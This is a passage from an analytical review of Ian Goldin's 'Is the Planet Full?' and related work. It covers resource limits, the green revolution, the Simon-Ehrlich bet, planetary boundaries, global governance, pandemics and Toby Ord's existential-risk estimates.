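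Energy need not run short, since sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at several thousand times the rate at which people use energy, and the price of solar panels has fallen by more than 80 per cent since Goldin's book appeared. But Lenton, Pichler and Weisz (2016), in *Revolutions in energy input and material cycling in Earth history*, argue that clean energy alone would not be enough, and that societies would also have to recycle their materials, including the metals in solar panels and cables. After earlier jumps in the energy available to life, such as the evolution of photosynthesis, conditions settled only once organisms were recycling the waste products.

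Anthony Hartwell's chapter covers metals. In Goldin's summary, Hartwell expects energy and the climate to restrict mining before the ore runs out. Miners take the richest deposits first. To get one tonne of copper, they have to dig and crush 50 tonnes of rock that is 2 per cent copper, or 200 tonnes of rock that is 0.5 per cent. As the ore gets poorer, each tonne of metal takes more fuel and leaves more waste.

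Published reserves are a poor guide to when a metal will run out, because they include only what companies have found and can mine profitably at current prices. The world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted more than twice that amount, and reserves are now nearly a billion tonnes.

Recycling saves a great deal of energy. Melting down used aluminium takes about 5 per cent of the energy needed to make it from ore, because most of that energy goes into separating the metal from oxygen, which has to happen only once. But metal still in use, such as a window frame in a wall, isn't available to recycle. If demand grows by 3 per cent a year and products last twenty years, today's scrap comes from a time when demand was only 55 per cent of its present level. Even with perfect recycling, mines would have to supply the other 45 per cent. Recycling can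 replace mining only when the stock of metal in use stops growing, which a stable population would make easier.

### The record of invention

In *Can we feed the world without wrecking the environment?*, Godfray (2019) identifies three waves of Malthusian pessimism. The Industrial Revolution countered the first, in the 1790s, and the green revolution countered the second, in the 1960s and 1970s. He puts two question marks beside the third, which began with the food price shock of 2008.

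The green revolution is the best evidence that invention can move a limit in time. Traditional wheat grows tall, and a lot of fertiliser makes its ears heavy enough to topple the stalks. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed it with dwarf varieties that stayed upright, so farmers could use fertiliser and irrigation to grow more grain without ruining the crop. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Ord thinks something like the famines Ehrlich predicted might have happened under the old methods. In Ord's terms, Ehrlich mistook a soft limit for a hard one when he wrote that no crash programme could prevent them.

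The new crops had drawbacks. Farmers in Punjab have been pumping groundwater faster than rain replaces it, and fertiliser runs off into rivers and the sea. Godfray (2014), in *The Challenge of Feeding 10 Billion People Sustainably and Equitably*, says that the world made progress on hunger between 1970 and 2005 but less on malnutrition. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said that his work had given the world about thirty years and that population growth still had to slow.

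Ehrlich also lost a famous bet about metals. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, let Ehrlich choose any raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the bundle rose by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would. The world gained more than 800 million people in that decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

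Simon was partly lucky. The bet began when metals were expensive, and a cartel that had been holding up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski replayed the bet in 2010 for the ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six in ten. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy later measured the prices in hours of work. By that measure Simon wins most of the time, because wages have usually risen faster than metal prices. Metal prices over a single decade therefore reflect booms and recessions more than scarcity. The evidence over longer periods favours Simon more, at least for things that people own and sell. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on measures such as global temperature and carbon dioxide, and he refused it.

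Goldin's own example of what invention can do is the Haber process, which he uses to show that the same discovery can feed people and kill them. Fritz Haber, a German chemist, found how to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch made the process work in a factory by 1913:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Industrial ammonia synthesis needs an iron catalyst, high pressure and a temperature of 400 to 500°C. Ammonia is the basis of nitrogen fertiliser, without which farmers could feed only about half of today's population on present diets.

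Goldin is right that the ammonia process had a double use, but he wrongly links it to chlorine gas and Zyklon B, neither of which it produced. Manufacturers made chlorine by passing electricity through salt water, and Haber directed the German army's chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915. Zyklon B was a cyanide pesticide that grew out of research at Haber's institute, and its makers obtained the cyanide largely from sugar-beet waste. The SS later used it to murder about a million people. The ammonia process did supply explosives, because chemists can turn ammonia into nitric acid and then into nitrates. This kept Germany's guns firing after the British navy cut off its imports of Chilean saltpetre.

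### Damage that has no price

The best-known attempt to measure the limits that markets miss also covers fertiliser. In 2009 scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed nine planetary boundaries, safe levels for processes such as climate change, species loss and freshwater use. They judged that humanity had crossed three, for climate, biodiversity and nitrogen. Mongabay's *The nine boundaries humanity must respect to keep the planet habitable* (2021) put the count at four or more. By 2023 it was six, and in 2025 scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research added ocean acidification as the seventh, leaving only the ozone layer and airborne particles within safe levels.

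Part of the rise from three to seven crossed boundaries reflects changes in what was measured. In 2009 the group had no figure for synthetic chemicals and counted only blue water. Later teams set a figure for the chemicals and added green water. The scientists also set each boundary at the cautious end of their uncertainty, so crossing one means that the risk is rising, not that collapse has begun. In Ord's terms, the boundaries are closer to soft limits than to hard ones. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Planet of No Return* goes further and rejects the idea that humanity has exceeded a natural carrying capacity, arguing that people have long reshaped ecosystems to support more of themselves. This is true of farmland but less convincing for the climate, which nobody has yet learned to manage.

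Population growth explains only part of this damage. According to Dasgupta (2025), in *Human Impact on the Biosphere*, world output has grown about 13-fold since 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people. The population has grown a little more than threefold, so output per person has grown about fourfold and accounts for more of the increase.

Ian Johnson's chapter returns to *The Limits to Growth* forty years after the report used a computer to model the world. The report's main scenario did not show collapse before the twenty-first century, though readers have often treated it as a failed prophecy. In 2008, the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared thirty years of data with the model and found that the world was following that scenario closely. Gaya Herrington, a Dutch researcher, repeated the test in 2021 with four scenarios. The closest fits were one with twice the original resources,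 where pollution eventually causes a collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, where growth stops but the decline is milder. These two scenarios had barely diverged by 2020, so the data could not yet distinguish between them.

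## Governance and systemic risk: Goldin's answer and the Oxford Martin School

Politics will partly determine which of these scenarios the world follows, and in his closing chapter Goldin asks whether anyone is in a position to act. The most serious pressures of a growing population cross national borders, so no government can deal with them alone. Most international bodies date from the 1940s and have not kept up. Any large plan needs the consent of many governments, and usually of companies and voters too, so many groups can block a plan that none can carry out alone. Goldin concludes that how full the planet is depends more on how well people manage their combined demands than on how many people there are.

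Climate change is his clearest case. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $20 and prevents $100 of damage, spread across the world. A country that would have suffered 1 per cent of the damage pays $20 and gains $1, so its government has little reason to act, although the world would be $80 better off. UN climate conferences also decide by consensus, which lets a few determined governments weaken an agreement that most others want.

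Goldin makes a similar argument about food and water. The technology writer David Wood's blog post *The burning need for better supra-national governance* (dw2, 2013) summarises a 2013 lecture in which Goldin used the example of the Aral Sea in Central Asia, which dried up as several countries took water for themselves. The history fits his point badly. Soviet planners began diverting the rivers to cotton fields around 1960, and the sea had lost about half its area by 1991, while one government still controlled almost the whole basin. Putting a shared resource under a single authority doesn't protect it if that authority puts cotton production ahead of fishing.

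Goldin calls migration an orphan issue because no international organisation has authority over it. Low birth rates are leaving rich countries short of workers, while Africa's workforce is growing and may outnumber the available jobs. In 2018, 152 governments voted for a UN compact on migration, but it isn't legally binding.

### Why global institutions fail

Goldin had set out his explanation in *Divided Nations* (2013), the book he was launching with that lecture. He blamed governments for putting local interests first and for giving international institutions no clear direction, and voters for not demanding more. He had served on two commissions on reforming the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and said neither led to reform because governments want such institutions to stay weak.

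Goldin's examples of success were air traffic control and the international post. He says these work because nobody involved has a conflicting interest. That makes them poor models for climate or water, where some countries would have to give something up.

The political scientist Fred Lawson, who reviewed the book, describes three remedies that Goldin proposes. A small group of countries with a strong interest in a problem should deal with it, instead of all countries at once. They should break the problem into parts and settle these one at a time. They should also leave much of the work to networks of professionals from different governments, who tend to be more committed to targets they have agreed among themselves than to targets set by a ministry.

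The first remedy would make agreement on climate change much easier, since the G20 countries produce about three-quarters of the world's greenhouse gases. But it would also exclude the Maldives, which rising seas may submerge.

Lawson mainly objects that Goldin never settles whom governance should be effective for. Governments that ignored the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, did so because it suited them, and for them the system worked well. If he is right, better-designed institutions will achieve little until governments want different things.

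### How connections spread a shock

In *The Butterfly Defect* (2014), Goldin and the economist Mike Mariathasan added a second problem, systemic risk, which is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads through the whole. They argue that globalisation increases this risk through the same connections that make people richer. Their leading example was the 2008 financial crisis. Goldin said in his lecture that finance had the best-staffed and best-connected regulators of any global system. If they could not understand what they were regulating, he saw little hope for systems with weaker supervision.

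A pandemic carried by air travel shows how the mechanism works. Suppose cases in one city double every three days and a fixed share of the residents fly abroad each day, so the number of infected passengers also doubles every three days. If governments cancel 90 per cent of flights, they cut each day's number of infected passengers to a tenth, but the outbreak grows tenfold in about ten days (3 × log₂10), so the disease reaches other countries only about ten days later. Cancelling 99 per cent of flights delays it by about twenty days. Stopping the outbreak in the first city would help everyone far more, but other countries have no power to do it.

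SARS spread this way in 2003. An infected doctor from southern China spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Toronto, Singapore and Hanoi. Health workers contained it after 774 deaths, partly because patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill. People with COVID-19 could infect others before they felt ill, and the disease spread worldwide.

Goldin called it a myth that a country can isolate itself, but New Zealand did so for almost two years. Its government closed the border in March 2020, quarantined returning citizens and eliminated the infections already inside the country. By the end of 2021, when most adults had received a vaccine, about fifty of its five million people had died of COVID-19. Few countries that are not islands could have copied this policy, and it separated many families. But the result supports Tim Pendry's comment under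 Wood's post that the world needs firebreaks as well as coordination.

The pandemic otherwise bore out Goldin's warning. In *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*, Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023) put excess deaths at around 20 million and cite projections of lasting economic losses above $50 trillion. They estimate that the world spent at most about $20 billion a year preparing for pandemics, or $200 billion over the 2010s, which makes the projected losses some 250 times the decade's spending.

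### Would better governance make more room?

Preparing for pandemics leaves almost everyone better off. Other kinds of governance only divide a fixed amount, as when a treaty decides who takes water from a river.

Fishing is a case where rules can increase the total catch. In the standard model, a fish stock grows fastest at half its natural size, and slowly when there are few fish to breed or the sea is nearly full of them. If S is the stock as a share of its natural size, yearly growth is proportional to S × (1 − S). Fleets that compete without limits might reduce the stock to a fifth of its natural size, where S × (1 − S) is 0.16, compared with 0.25 at half. If they agreed to let the stock recover to half, they could eventually catch 56 per cent more fish every year, though they would have to catch less in the meantime.

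Migration can also increase the world's total output, because the same person usually produces much more in a rich country than in a poor one. The World Bank estimated in 2005 that if migrants added 3 per cent to rich countries' workforces by 2025, the world's income would be $356 billion a year higher. This supports Goldin's view that management affects how many people the world can support well, although voters in rich countries would have to accept the newcomers.

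In Ord's terms, most good governance lets a society live safely beyond its soft limit but does much less to raise the hard limit, which already assumes the best available policies. Ord adds that political limits are harder to calculate than technical ones but just as important.

In Ord's meat example, the choice of words affects which remedy people look for. "Overpopulation" suggests fewer births, probably in poor countries, while his alternative, "shocking selfishness", suggests that the rich should change their habits. Ord doesn't think such a change is hopeless, and cites the growth of vegetarianism, civil rights and environmentalism.

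In *Ten Billion* (2013), Stephen Emmott, a scientist at Microsoft Research, argued that only a radical change in behaviour could prevent disaster and that people would not make that change. Goldin accepts much of this diagnosis, but replies that the danger comes from human decisions and so is not inevitable, and that a larger population also has more people to solve problems. They disagree less about food and water than about what governments and voters can be persuaded to do, which the evidence in the resource chapters can't settle.

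Recent events give Emmott's side some support. Stiglitz and Rodrik (2024), in *Rethinking Global Governance*, observe that the world needs global governance to deal with climate change and viruses, but that cooperation is limited. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after three years of talks, but left the rules for sharing virus samples and vaccines to a later annex. The United States had already announced that it was leaving the organisation.

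There are also successes, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The layer is now on course to recover fully. Diplomatic Courier's *Governance for a healthy economy* describes how Charles Sabel and David Victor, two American scholars, use the protocol as a model for climate policy. Its negotiators had advantages that climate negotiators lack, because only a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were within reach. But technical committees worked out industry by industry what could be replaced and when, which is close to Goldin's idea of professional networks.

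Solar power got cheaper with even less cooperation. German subsidies created a large market after 2000, Chinese factories expanded to supply it, and the price fell for everyone. Neither country needed a global treaty. Goldin's thesis is most useful when it leads to policies like these, which a few governments can start without waiting for the rest. A planner can do very little with the claim that the planet is not full if it depends on every large country cooperating at once.

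### The Commission for Future Generations

Goldin was also trying to put his ideas into practice. In September 2012 the Oxford Martin School set up a Commission for Future Generations, with Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, as chair and Goldin as vice-chair. Its 19 members published *Now for the Long Term* in October 2013. They wanted politicians and companies to look beyond the next election or quarterly report, and their recommendations included:

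- a coalition of G20 countries, 30 companies and 40 cities to act on climate change
- "sunset clauses" that would make publicly funded international institutions justify their continued existence
- an end to harmful subsidies for fossil fuels and farming, with the money going to the poor
- Worldstat, an independent body to improve the world's statistics
- CyberEx, an early warning system for attacks on computer networks
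- a network of "Fit Cities" to reduce diseases such as diabetes.

The climate coalition and the sunset clauses follow directly from *Divided Nations*. The coalition is a smaller group of willing parties, and the clauses address Goldin's complaint in the lecture that governments never close an international organisation.

*Looking Past the Inbox* (2013), a review from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was mostly favourable. The reviewer praised the proposals but found them politically unrealistic, asking, for example, how anyone would persuade India's parliament to abolish farm subsidies that peasant communities live on. The reviewer also noted that the Commission never used the word "sovereignty", and accused it of treating a lack of knowledge as the main obstacle. That charge is unfair to Lamy, who said at the launch, according to the Oxford Martin School, "What's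 missing is not the knowledge, it's the action." But the Commission did not explain why politicians who lose votes by acting would start to act.

Events over the next year confirmed the criticism. The Oxford Martin School's *Taking action now, for the long term* (2014) says people had accessed the report online more than a million times and describes progress on four of the recommendations. All four were still at the stage of meetings and proposals. A working group was drafting a proposal for Worldstat. The School was looking for countries to join the climate coalition, discussing an index of long-term thinking with the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and talking to the Mayor of London's office about Fit Cities.

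The broader idea made more progress. In September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of their Pact for the Future. Many people had campaigned for it, including Ord, one of Hale's co-authors, so it is hard to say how much the Commission contributed. The declaration imposes no legal duties. In *One year in practice*, a follow-up by the School of International Futures, ambassadors involved in the effort were still calling on governments to act on it.

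### Reviews and Goldin's later work

*Is the Planet Full?* attracted less attention than the Commission's report. *Nature* reviewed it in June 2014, and Thong Ho and Viet-Ngu Hoang reviewed it for the Australian journal *The Economic Record* in 2015. On the London School of Economics' review site, Jarvis praised the book for bringing together diverse opinions from different fields. This range is the book's strength, but its contributors rarely respond to each other. For example, no chapter tries to weigh Ord's case for more people against Malhi's figures on energy use.

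The endorsements are less independent than they look. Two of the five people whose praise Goldin prints on his website, Julia Marton-Lefèvre and the economist Nicholas Stern, sat on his Commission. Ehrlich did not, and his remark about gaps in the scholars' knowledge is the only criticism among the five.

Goldin has since extended the argument without changing it much. In *Rescue* (2021), he treated COVID-19 as a product of badly managed globalisation and argued for more cooperation rather than closing borders. In *The Shortest History of Migration* (2024), he defended migration as a source of progress that ageing countries will increasingly need. This shifts the emphasis from a planet filling up to rich countries running short of young people, in line with the lower population projections made since 2014.

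### Systemic risk and extinction

Goldin's introduction names pandemics and growing computing power as potentially grave challenges, but no chapter is about either. Other researchers at the Oxford Martin School were working on both. The School's brochure *Tackling the challenges of the 21st century*, from about 2014, lists a programme on how failures spread through networks, which is close to Goldin's subject. It also lists the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which studied the long-term effects of technologies such as artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. Ord was a fellow of that programme when he wrote his chapter.

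He later turned to the worst outcomes such technologies could have. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He put the chance of one within the next hundred years at about one in six. His estimates for particular causes, which he presents as rough judgements, differ enormously:

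| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

The pressures that *Is the Planet Full?* mostly discusses are near the bottom of this list. They could still kill hundreds of millions of people, but Ord thinks humanity would very probably survive and recover. COVID-19 was a systemic disaster that killed about one person in 400, yet the world's population grew throughout.

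The two kinds of risk also call for different policies. After 2008, governments made banks hold more capital, and after SARS several Asian countries improved their plans for epidemics. Governments can't learn this way from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, so they would have to act before one happens. The systemic crises Goldin studies still matter here because they can make extinction more likely without causing it directly. Ord calls these indirect contributors risk factors. His main example is war between great powers, which could lead them to build more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating on other problems.

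Hale and colleagues list managing existential risks as one of four subjects for the UN declaration, alongside sustainability, new technology and long-term development. Ord is now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, which studies how governments and companies can manage the risks of artificial intelligence.
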